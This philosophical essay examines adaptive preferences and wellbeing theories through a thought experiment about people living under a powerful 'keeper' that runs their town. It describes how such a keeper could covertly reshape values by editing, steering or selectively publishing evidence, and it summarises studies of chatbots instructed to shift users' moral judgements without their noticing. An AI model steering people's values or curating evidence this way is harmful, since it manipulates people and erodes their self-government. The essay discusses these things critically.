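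The fox has no evidence that the grapes are sour. Mara may similarly be wrong about the council, which did build the bus stop she campaigned for. Raibley holds that people don't really value something if they are ignorant of its true nature, and it seems fair to apply the same standard to indifference. If Mara would care about the council again as soon as someone reminded her of the bus stop, her present indifference is weak evidence of what matters to her.

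### The grass counter and the contented slave

Most subjective theories of wellbeing allow people to be wrong about how to get what they care about, but not about whether it is worth caring about. The man who spends his life counting blades of grass and the slave who is content with slavery are standard examples used against this view. Many people think that such lives seem to go well to the people living them, but don't.

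The examples bother people for different reasons. People find the grass counter's passion pointless, though nobody forced him to care about grass. The slave may care about ordinary things, such as doing careful work and being on good terms with the household, but it bothers people that she came to value her life by adapting to oppression. Residents who adapt to custody will usually be more like the slave, since people don't find it strange to love music and grandchildren.

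Tiberius's answer, as the review of *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews presents it, goes roughly like this:

1. Something can be good for a person only if they can see it as good for them.
2. Any criticism of a person's values must therefore start from something else in their own outlook, such as their other values or their feelings.
3. Criticism of this kind can show that a grass counter or a contented slave is not doing well.
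4. Where no such criticism succeeds, their lives could be going well.

There is often plenty to criticise. The counter may be neglecting his health, which he needs even just to keep counting. He may also notice that he feels wretched on evenings when nobody visits. Tiberius thinks people's feelings can show them parts of their wellbeing they had overlooked, so the counter's misery might show that he cares about company more than he admits.

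The concession in the last step is easier to accept for the grass counter than for the slave. If nothing else could ever engage him, it is hard to say what his friends should offer him instead. The obvious alternative for the slave is freedom, because people much like her are free and glad of it.

### A captive whose values all fit together

Suppose Ines served on the council with Mara. After thirty years of open custody, she takes pride in being an easy resident and is glad that somebody more capable is in charge. She now thinks people were never fit to run a town. She also loves her grandson and her garden. These attitudes have been stable for decades, they suit her emotions, and she stands by them when her grandson asks her what the council was like. Her values don't conflict with one another.

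Tiberius could still object that Ines neglects something she needs, because power over the keeper would protect the rest of what she cares about, as health does for the grass counter. Without that power, she couldn't stop the keeper from moving her grandson to the far end of its territory. This objection is serious if the keeper is capricious, but if the keeper is almost perfectly reliable, Ines can reply that she hardly needs power because what she cares about is already secure.

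Ines's feelings might also suggest that she is less happy with the arrangement than she believes, for example if she becomes irritable whenever the keeper announces a new bus route. But if she hears the announcements with mild interest and goes back to her roses, a critic has nothing left in her outlook to appeal to, and Tiberius has to accept that her life may be going well.

Tiberius can still say that custody harmed Ines. She might have had a fuller life in a free town, with values she could have fulfilled there, and the keeper may have wronged her by preventing it. The harder problem is that the more completely a person adapts to captivity, the fewer grounds her own values give for criticizing it. A keeper that left Ines with some regrets would be open to more criticism on her behalf than one whose rule had gradually removed them all.

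Raibley also asks whether Ines's values bring her joy. He draws on research about motivation that distinguishes promotion-values, which bring pleasure and excitement when people pursue them, from prevention-values, which rest on a sense of obligation and bring only relief or security. According to a leading model in this research, people who live up to ideals that others have imposed on them usually feel calm but tend to find their lives joyless and empty. Ines's calm is therefore little evidence by itself that she is flourishing. On Raibley's view, she isn't flourishing if being a good resident never gives her more than a feeling of safety and the same is true of most of her life. But her garden and her grandson may give her all the joy she needs.

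### Does it matter where a value came from?

A critic could find no fault with the parts of Ines's outlook and still call it defective because of its origin. She came to hold it only because custody closed off the alternative.

As a general rule, this condemns too much. A runner whose knees give out may take up swimming and come to love it more than he ever loved running. He loves swimming only because he lost an option, and nobody thinks the worse of that love. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) reports that philosophers disagree widely about what is wrong with adapted preferences, and that Dale Dorsey considers adaptation a red herring. In his view, anything wrong with a preference like Ines's must be something other than the fact that she adapted.

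*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adapted preferences are irrational because people change what their own reasons mean. Ines might have joined the council because she wanted "a voice", and she might now say she has one because the keeper's assistants always listen politely to her views on roses. If "a voice" used to mean that her opinion could change the result, she now means something else by it. The runner doesn't do this, because he never pretends that swimming is running. The reply seems right about people who fool themselves in this way, but it doesn't apply to Ines if she says plainly that she has no voice and doesn't want one.

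Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He asks whether the person would endorse the preference if they reflected on it, so a preference that arose unconsciously can pass even if they never have. He counts preferences as adaptive whether people first formed them in response to their options or changed them later.

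It is hard to decide how much reflection to require. People can reflect for a while and still endorse something silly, but if they had to know everything relevant about every alternative, nobody's preferences would qualify. Bruckner acknowledges both problems. Ines faces another, because she has to reflect using the beliefs that thirty years of custody have given her. She can at least compare her life now with the council she remembers, while her grandson knows about the council only from her.

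The origin of a value seems to matter mainly as a reason to examine it more closely. Unconscious adaptation relieves the pain of wanting something whether or not the thing was worth having, so people who have adapted this way should be less sure that they gave up nothing important. They may examine the change and find that they are content with it.

### What the adapted value costs

Another view is that adapted values are bad for people only when they deprive them of other goods. If custody has transformed Ines in the way Terlazzo describes, being looked after may now be good for her, although it would have been bad for her when she was a councillor. The remaining question is which other goods she goes without.

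The philosopher Serene Khader, who writes about women in poor countries and the aid workers who try to help them, gives a more demanding answer in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She worries about preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions hostile to it, and that the person would probably give up after thinking them over in better conditions. A clear case is a mother who believes she deserves less food than her sons. Custody is harder to classify, because Ines is well fed, healthy and loved. She counts as a worrying case only if basic flourishing includes some control over the rules one lives under, and only if she would want that control back once she had experienced it, which nobody inside custody can find out.

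Khader also warns against assuming that people who accept bad terms have been damaged by them. Often they are making the best bargain available. Ines may praise the keeper because its assistants give more seeds to residents who praise it. In that case her values haven't adapted, and she would vote against the keeper given the chance.

Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, considers the theory that only enjoyment makes a life better, and that it does so more when the thing enjoyed is worth wanting. In one of his cases, which is close to custody, a woman with a great life is oppressed but not deprived, and she comes to like the oppression she used to dislike. Her total enjoyment stays the same, but some of it now comes from something worthless, so Fanciullo concludes that adapting has made her worse off. In another case, a woman who is both oppressed and deprived enjoys nothing until she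 adapts. He thinks adapting makes her slightly better off, because a little enjoyment of something worthless is better than none.

The numbers below are invented, and they assume that enjoying one's own subjection counts for a fifth as much as enjoying music or family.

| | Enjoyment from music and family | Enjoyment from being governed | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adapting | 10 | 0 | 10 |
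| After adapting, same total enjoyment | 7 | 3 | 7.6 |
| After adapting, new enjoyment on top | 10 | 3 | 10.6 |
| After adapting, starting from no enjoyment | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |

So even on this theory, adapting harms Ines only if her pleasure in being governed has displaced better pleasures. A woman who has stopped going to rehearsals because she prefers the keeper's announcements has lost something, but if Ines gardens as much as ever and also likes the announcements, she has gained a little. The verdict of harm also depends on the claim that a capable guardian's care offers nothing worth enjoying, which Ines would dispute. Tiberius and Raibley couldn't simply overrule her, since neither ranks values by their objective worth.

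### Talking someone out of an adapted value

Suppose Mara never let go, and wants to persuade Ines that the council mattered. Tiberius gives several reasons to be careful. Arguing with people about what they value can cause pain and damage a friendship. Even when a value doesn't suit people, succeeding by its standards tends to bring them benefits such as pleasure or a sense of accomplishment, which they may lose if they give up the value.

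Tiberius thinks overriding a person's values can make sense when those values are truly harmful and the person could change. The helper also needs the right relationship with the person, which depends on trust, closeness and tact, and enough knowledge to judge whether all these conditions are met. The conditions become stricter as the methods become more intrusive, from advice to force. Her examples of values harmful enough to override include those of someone in a cult that endangers their life. Ines's pride in being an easy resident is much less dangerous.

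Even good advice can fail or do harm. Tiberius returns to Joe, the gay evangelical Christian, and imagines being a friend who urges him to find another church. Joe might be unable to stop believing that living as a gay man leads to damnation. He might also conclude that his friend has never understood his faith, and lose one of the few people he can talk to. Ines might similarly admit that Mara had won the argument and still feel guilty every time she complained about the buses.

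If custody is permanent, Ines could be worse off if Mara succeeds than if she fails, because Mara would have revived a wish that the keeper will never grant. If custody were about to end, the same conversation could give Ines twenty good years on a new council, so the case for having it would be much stronger.

Trying to change Ines's adapted value now might do her more harm than good, but that doesn't mean the value was good for her in the first place.

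### What happens when people give up goals

Illness and old age close off goals much as custody does. Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues developed a questionnaire in which people report how easily they usually stop putting effort and thought into an important goal they have to give up, and how readily they find new ones. In their studies, which included students, older adults and parents of children with cancer, people who found it easier to let go generally reported less distress. People who readily took up new goals also tended to report more positive feelings and a stronger sense of purpose.

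Most of this research compares different people, so part of the pattern may be because cheerful people find it easier to let go and start again. It also measures how people feel, which hedonists and value theorists interpret differently. But it suggests that letting go of the council would mainly bring Mara relief, and that she would need something new to care about if she wanted more than that.

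Control over one's life is harder to replace than a particular goal. A student who gives up on medical school still has the power to choose something else, and she recovers by using it. In open custody, Mara keeps most of that power, so the research is a fair guide to how she might cope with losing the council. In managed custody, the keeper would also choose her new goals, so research on people who chose their own provides little evidence about how she would cope.

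Medical researchers have found a related problem when they ask patients to rate their quality of life. Seriously ill people sometimes rate it much as they did before, or much as healthy people do. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz attributed this to what they called response shift. A patient may now use a different standard for what counts as good, or understand "quality of life" in a new way, neither of which is a change of values. A patient's values may also change, so that they care more about some parts of life and less about others.

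To distinguish a lowered standard from a real change in values, researchers sometimes ask patients to rate their earlier life again by their present standard. Suppose Mara rated her life 7 out of 10 in the free town and rates it 7 again after five years of custody. If she now rates her life in the free town 9, her standard has probably dropped. If she still rates it 7, she may really have come to care about different things. But this method depends on accurate memory, and someone with sour grapes is likely to remember the council as worse than it was.

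*Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018) describes what is wrong with treating every contented report from people in hard circumstances as a sign of lowered standards. Many disabled people deny that disability is a disadvantage, and routinely distrusting what they say about their own lives is an injustice. But people also adapt to mistreatment and say they are satisfied, so believing every such report would leave real deprivation unaddressed. A wheelchair user who says her life is good may know more about it than outsiders do. She can also say that the lack of a lift makes it worse, and campaign for one. Ines's contentment would be better evidence that her life is good if she too could complain and get results.

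### Is there a shortcut to wellbeing?

On the values-based theory, there is no easy shortcut to living well, and Raibley counts this in the theory's favour. He says that pleasure isn't so hard to obtain. People can also satisfy more of their desires by cultivating desires for things they already have, and can become more satisfied with life by lowering their standards. But it is harder for them to change what they really care about.

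Fanciullo discusses an objection to the view that wellbeing depends on seeing oneself as getting what one wants. On this view, it seems that a woman doing back-breaking work in a poor country could gain as much from a book of jokes as from an education, if she kept her mind on the jokes. He replies partly that it is hard to concentrate on what one has when one is hungry or in pain. People in comfortable captivity are neither, so this part of his reply doesn't apply to them, and the view implies that a book of jokes would do a lot for their wellbeing.

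On a values-based theory, laughing at jokes all evening wouldn't work, because Mara would still care about the council. Raibley is right that she couldn't quickly stop caring just because it would be convenient. He also requires people to identify stably with their values, so a new enthusiasm wouldn't count as a value until it had lasted.

But his claim is about how hard it is to manipulate one's own values, and the fox doesn't manipulate anything. If Ines lost interest in the council without trying, she needed no skill or effort. At most she needed time, and people in custody have decades of it. The no-shortcut claim therefore holds for people who want to feel better about their lives this year, but it gives us much less reason to expect that a population would still care about self-government after thirty years without it.

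Raibley's fuller model of a flourishing agent adds some protection, because such a person's values change in response to evidence and don't appear or vanish "without rhyme or reason". Someone could object that this favours adapting, since a woman who went on drafting motions for a council that has gone would be ignoring strong evidence. But that evidence shows only that she can't govern the town, not that governing it was never worthwhile. She could stop drafting motions and still think that the townspeople ought to decide about their own buses. She would waste less time, but she would still be without something she valued.

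## Values shaped by the keeper, and people born into custody

Ines's values changed as she got used to custody over thirty years, though nobody set out to change them. But a keeper could also try to change what people value, perhaps out of kindness. On the figures used earlier, Mara's score in open custody rises from 6 to 46 once she stops caring about nursing and the council, so a keeper that wanted her to do well would have a reason to help her stop.

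The keeper could shape Mara's values in different ways. An editing keeper alters her brain one night, and she wakes up indifferent to the council. A steering keeper instead arranges what she encounters. It puts on an excellent choir on the evenings when she used to meet her neighbours about the buses, and its assistants praise her singing warmly but say little when she brings up politics. An informing keeper answers her questions truthfully and otherwise lets her make up her own mind.

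### Values that respond to evidence

Raibley holds that values should respond to evidence about the world and about oneself, and the editing keeper's work fails this test. Mara learned nothing overnight about the council or herself, so her new indifference isn't a response to evidence.

However, a cleverer editor could pass the test. It could leave Mara's interest in the council intact but change what she enjoys, so that public meetings bore her, and then invite her to one. She would be bored, and after a few more meetings she might stop caring about them. Everything after the first night would be a reasonable response to accurate evidence about herself.

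Raibley says that values should fit those parts of a person's emotions and drives that can't easily be changed. This is sensible advice for Claudia, the unhappy lawyer, who can change her career more easily than her temperament. But an editing keeper can change Mara's temperament as easily as her values, so it can make them fit by altering either one. Raibley can't simply rule out tampering with emotions, because treatment for depression does that too, and he counts psychological health as part of wellbeing. His best reply is probably that treatment restores the feelings people need in order to pursue what they value, whereas the keeper removed feelings that supported something Mara valued.

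The keeper who steers passes the test more easily. Mara enjoys the choir, the other singers are real, and the music is good. If she cares more about singing after a year of this, her values have followed her experience. People in a free town acquire values in much the same way. For example, a girl whose aunt takes her sailing every summer grows up loving boats.

Praise is more suspect than pleasant experience. Raibley considers a version of Claudia's story in which her parents made her loyal to wealth and status by criticising her and withholding affection whenever she acted on other values. They also defended their ideals with bad arguments that she still can't answer. Raibley would call the values she ends up with inauthentic. Her parents' affection was evidence of what they wanted from her, but not of whether wealth would suit her. The assistants' praise has the same fault if they praise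 whatever keeps Mara away from politics, but if they praise her only when she sings well, they are telling her something true about her singing.

### Evidence that the keeper has chosen

A keeper can mislead people without telling them anything false. Suppose Mara's old council made 100 decisions, of which 60 were good and 40 were bad. The keeper publishes accurate records of ten of the bad ones. If Mara takes these for a typical sample, she will conclude that the council nearly always failed. But if she knows that the keeper picked the records to discredit the council, they should hardly change her opinion, because the keeper could have found ten bad decisions even if the council had been right 90 percent of the time.

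Responding well to evidence therefore includes considering how it was selected. Mara can do this if she knows what the keeper is doing, but a keeper that is steering her has no need to tell her. It might also avoid arguments about the council altogether and make every other way of spending an evening delightful.

We can't require unselected evidence, because none exists. Parents choose their children's schools, editors choose which stories to print, and a person's place of birth determines most of what they see. But in a free town, these influences come from many people who disagree. If Mara's parents had despised politics, she could still have met a teacher who loved it. A single keeper may select all the schools, stories and teachers.

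A reasonable test is whether evidence against a value could reach the person if it existed. Mara's love of the choir passes if she can still meet her neighbours, read the full council records and find out why rehearsals are always on a Thursday. It fails if the keeper would quietly have removed anything likely to put her off. This test goes beyond Raibley's requirement, which concerns how well a person responds to information, because someone could respond perfectly to a biased selection. He does say that people don't really value things whose true nature they don't know, but Mara may know everything about the choir and still not know what the keeper has hidden about the alternatives.

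### How much AI assistants influence values now

Even a keeper that informs people might influence their values more than it intended. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested AI assistants in a similar role. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three strangers' dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current city. After each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

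Before writing on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to promote any value or recommend a decision.

People who chatted with the chatbot shifted towards personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, and away from social ones, such as security and caring for others, compared with those who only read the summary. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6 (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted.

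On Tiberius's account, values are stable, so a shift that fades within the hour is better described as a change in which values come to mind than as a change in what someone values. But Mara might talk to the keeper's assistants every day for forty years, and this experiment can't show whether many small shifts would add up. All three chatbots also moved people in much the same direction, so consulting a second one might not have corrected the influence of the first.

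Chatbots that try to change people's minds can have longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them. They discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and the other four with a chatbot that had no such instructions. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, with effect sizes between 0.74 and 1.58. Two weeks later the effects were larger (1.04 to 2.07). The other chatbot produced no change. Participants didn't realise that anyone was trying to persuade them, and they found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing.

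This comes much closer to steering, and the participants' failure to notice it is worrying. But the sample was small, and the effects grew for two weeks after a short conversation, which is surprising enough to need replication. The participants also changed their judgements of particular scenarios without changing how severely they wanted to punish anyone. Someone can judge a lie more harshly than before and still care about honesty just as much. In a similar but longer experiment with 124 people, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed each with a chatbot designed to have a consistent moral outlook, and then judged them again. The paper concludes that such chatbots change people's morality.

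People may also hand over their judgement without any pressure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for "value judgment distortion potential", in which users delegate moral judgements to the AI and so risk replacing their own values with its own. In a severe case, a user might say that they trust only the AI's ethical guidance. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

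Nearly all the users in the moderate and severe cases asked for moral verdicts, often on a partner or relative, and they rarely disagreed with the answers. Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Such conversations apparently became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why. Many residents might therefore prefer an informing keeper to tell them what to think.

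Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which a user's values had demonstrably been distorted. This is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, because they could detect it only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. A user whose values had been changed successfully wouldn't recognise any harm. For example, if an editing keeper made Mara indifferent to the council, she wouldn't complain about the change.

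The figures have other limits. Two of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Claude rated the conversations. Over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

### Would the keeper be entitled to override Mara's values?

Tiberius sets conditions for overriding someone's values for their own good. They concern harm, the person's ability to change, and the helper's relationship with the person and knowledge of them. These conditions are an odd fit for a keeper, because the keeper created the conflict between Mara's values and her circumstances.

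Tiberius gives drug addiction as an example of a case where it may be necessary to override someone's values. Addiction threatens the person's health whatever their friends do, but Mara's wish for a say in the town harms her only because the keeper has abolished the council. The keeper could remove the harm by reopening the council, which would also give her something she values. If an employer locked the only wheelchair entrance, we wouldn't accept that a wheelchair user's wish to get into work was harmful and that she needed help to overcome it.

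The keeper might reply that reopening the council would be dangerous, perhaps because human government would lead to a war. If so, Mara's value might be harmful after all, much as a wish to drive is harmful for someone with severe epilepsy. But this argument depends on the keeper being right about the war, which nobody in custody can check.

The condition that a person must be able to change normally protects people like Jane, the novelist without talent, from pointless interference. A keeper who edits values can change anyone, so the condition no longer protects anybody. Steering is less certain to work, so a keeper who steers would have some reason to leave the most stubborn residents alone.

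Tiberius says that a helper needs trust, intimacy and skill. Many parents want what is best for their children but give poor advice because they still see them as they were at twelve. Divorced partners may know each other better than anyone else does and still be unable to help, because neither can assume that the other means well. The keeper is more like a divorced partner than a parent. It could know Mara intimately and choose its words perfectly, but she has good reason to doubt its motives, because it would have one less critic if she stopped wanting power.

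A keeper might have no such motive. If no complaint could ever trouble it, it gains nothing from Mara's silence, and she might come to trust it for good reasons. Tiberius also gives some weight to how far two people's lives are intertwined, since a husband who criticises his wife's values has to live with the results. The keeper's life hardly depends on Mara's, though hers depends on it in every way, so it could be wrong about her for forty years without suffering for it.

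Knowledge seems to be the keeper's strongest point. It may understand human psychology better than any therapist, and it could have decades of records about Mara. But it also has to know that she would be better off losing the value than getting the council back. It can't learn this by changing her and asking how she feels, because the edited Mara would say she was fine, and so would someone the keeper had badly harmed and then made content.

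Tiberius's conditions are least strict for advice, so an informing keeper could probably meet them by honestly advising Mara to find another interest, if she asked for its opinion. Editing her brain without her consent is at least as intrusive as force, and a keeper that could simply reopen the council would fail the first condition.

### Values as instructions to the keeper

Tiberius and Haybron argue that policies should promote what people themselves see as good for them. They call this rule pragmatic subjectivism and base it on respect for persons. As Tiberius summarises it, governments should promote pleasure for people who think a good life consists of pleasure, and excellence for those who think it consists of excellence, without assuming that either group is right.

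A keeper could follow this rule by editing people until they wanted what it already supplied. If it edited Mara so that she no longer wanted a say in the town, the rule would no longer require it to give her one. The rule makes sense only if the keeper doesn't choose the values it promises to serve, so it would have to go by the values Mara held before it interfered.

Even this doesn't quite work, because almost every policy changes people's values a little. A new library makes some people care about books. Nora Ammann, a researcher who writes about how AI might change human values, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes by how far the person determines the change for themselves. By that standard, the library is harmless because people can walk past it. The editing keeper's change is illegitimate because Mara has no part in it. The steering keeper's change falls in between, and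 is more legitimate if Mara knows about the steering and can easily avoid it.

Legitimacy isn't the same as wellbeing, however. If the keeper edits Mara and also gives her chess and gardening to love, it may have wronged her yet left her with a better life by her new values. Anyone who argues that the edit was bad for her, as well as wrong, must rely on her earlier values or on a requirement like Raibley's.

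### Born into custody

Ines's grandson, Teo, can't appeal to any earlier values. He was born in the twentieth year of open custody and has never seen an election. He values his family, his music and his comfort, as Piet does, and fulfils those values equally well, so he scores 46. He hasn't lost anything, and custody doesn't frustrate any of the values he holds.

One could complain on Teo's behalf that he would have had a better life in a free town, where he might have come to love nursing and politics and scored 66 like Mara. But this comparison uses total points. Measured by the share of their values that they fulfil, Teo gets 84 percent and Mara gets 66 percent in the free town. It is also hard to say what Teo's life in a free town would have been like. If his parents met at a dance that the keeper organised, he might never have been born without the keeper.

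He seems to have better grounds for complaining about his upbringing. Tiberius observes that raising children well includes giving them the right desires, and that it is unclear how a simple desire theory would determine which desires are right. Her own theory can do so, because it favours values that will help the child live a life of high fulfilment. But for a child in custody, this standard favours values that can be fulfilled there. If Ines taught Teo to love self-government, she would be preparing him for a lifetime of frustration.

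Mara has to decide what to teach her children, and the theory seems to imply that she should keep quiet about the council. It would have implied much the same for parents in slavery, which makes the theory hard to accept. Tiberius and Raibley's joint theory makes the implication a little less clear, because on that theory caring about something wholeheartedly is good for a person even if they fail at it. Teaching children to love self-government might also do them good if custody could end in their lifetime. But if custody is permanent, these benefits may not outweigh sixty years of failing to govern themselves.

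Some children will resist no matter what they are taught. Suppose Teo's sister Lotte argues with the keeper's assistants from the age of six, organises the other children, and can't bear to follow a rule that nobody will explain. By twenty she has learned to value what everyone around her values, and she is restless and irritable without knowing why. Her values don't suit her emotions, so both Tiberius and Raibley can say that she is doing badly. This is a complaint on Lotte's own terms, even though she has never wanted to vote. The research on autonomy gives some reason to suspect that most people are more like her than like Teo. If so, many people born into open custody would have the same complaint.

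It would be harder to show that Teo's contentment isn't really his own. Sharma and colleagues look for people whose value judgements are inauthentic, meaning that they don't match what the person really values. Regret is one sign that an AI has led people to act against their values. Some users who sent messages that the AI had written said afterwards, "it wasn't me". Teo could hardly say this about his whole outlook, because he has never had a different one.

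Sharma and colleagues also say that a person can be "situationally" empowered even in prison, if they understand their circumstances, judge by their own values and act on them. Teo could meet all three conditions and so count as situationally empowered, although he has no power over the keeper. Sharma and colleagues intend this as a measure of how AI assistants affect their users, and they recognise that losing influence over society is a different and more lasting kind of disempowerment.

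What the keeper lets Teo learn still matters. An informing keeper would let him read about elections, strikes and town meetings, and talk to Ines for as long as he liked. If he then went back to his music, it would be hard to call his contentment ignorant. If the keeper had removed the books about these things, Teo couldn't know that he was missing nothing. But he would know his family and his music as well as anyone does, so his ignorance of elections wouldn't make his success in family life and music any less good for him.

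### The capacity to value

Another possible complaint concerns Teo's ability to value things, regardless of what he values. In *Well-being, value fulfillment, and valuing capacities: Toward a more subjective hybrid* (2023), Tiberius considers a hybrid theory. According to the chapter's abstract on PhilPeople, she thinks that the debate between subjective and objective theories draws too sharp a line between them, and that earlier hybrids conceded more to the objective side.

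Woodard explains in *Hybrid Theories* that hybrids usually make wellbeing depend partly on the objective value of the things in a person's life and partly on how the person evaluates them. On such a theory, a love of great music might do Teo more good than a love of counting grass. A hybrid based on capacities for valuing, by contrast, needn't rank music above grass. It can let people decide what to value and require only that they are able to do so. Tiberius takes valuing to involve desire, emotion and judgement, so these capacities presumably include the ability to feel strongly about things, stay committed to them and reconsider them.

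Suppose Teo had grown up in managed custody instead, where the keeper chose his friends, his instrument and his hours of practice. He likes all of it and succeeds completely, so he scores 55, the combined weight of his three values. But he has never had to work out what he cares about, and would hardly know how. A theory could count this against him in several ways:

- The capacities might matter only as a means to fulfilling values. Teo fulfils all of his without them, so he still scores 55. This version is fully subjective, but it gives him no complaint.
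- They might be an additional good. If they had a weight of 20, he would score 55 and someone with the same successes and fully developed capacities would score 75.
- They might affect how much his successes count. If fulfilling a value benefits people only so far as they used these capacities in forming it, and Teo used them only half as much as he could have, his score would fall to about 28.

The second version isn't purely subjective, because the capacities would be good for Teo even if he didn't care about them and never would. Tiberius could reply that they are at least close to Teo's own point of view, since he couldn't have a view about what matters without some of them. This shows that he needs some capacity to value things, but not that more is always better for him. The joint theory with Raibley already departs from pure subjectivism in a similar way, because it counts wholehearted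 valuing as good for people even if they don't value being wholehearted.

The third version remains more subjective in one respect, because nothing can benefit Teo unless he values it. But it has harsh implications for people with limited capacities. A woman with advanced dementia may love her daughter without being able to reflect on that love at all, and it seems wrong to say that her daughter's visits therefore do her much less good. On the second version, dementia has deprived her of something, but her inability to reflect doesn't reduce the good the visits do her.

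If capacities are an additional good, Teo has a complaint about managed custody even if he doesn't want anything different. The same complaint applies to the editing keeper if it replaces people's values so often that they never practise forming their own. It mostly doesn't apply to open custody, where Teo can fall out with a friend, give up the trumpet, take up cooking and wonder whether he should have stuck with the trumpet. He can exercise his ability to value things in all these ways without having a vote.

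Developing children's capacities might also cause problems for the keeper. A child who learns to ask what is worth caring about may well ask who decides the bus routes, and conclude that the people who ride the buses should. If the keeper fully developed the capacities of children like Teo and Lotte, more of them would probably grow up to value the power it refused to give them.
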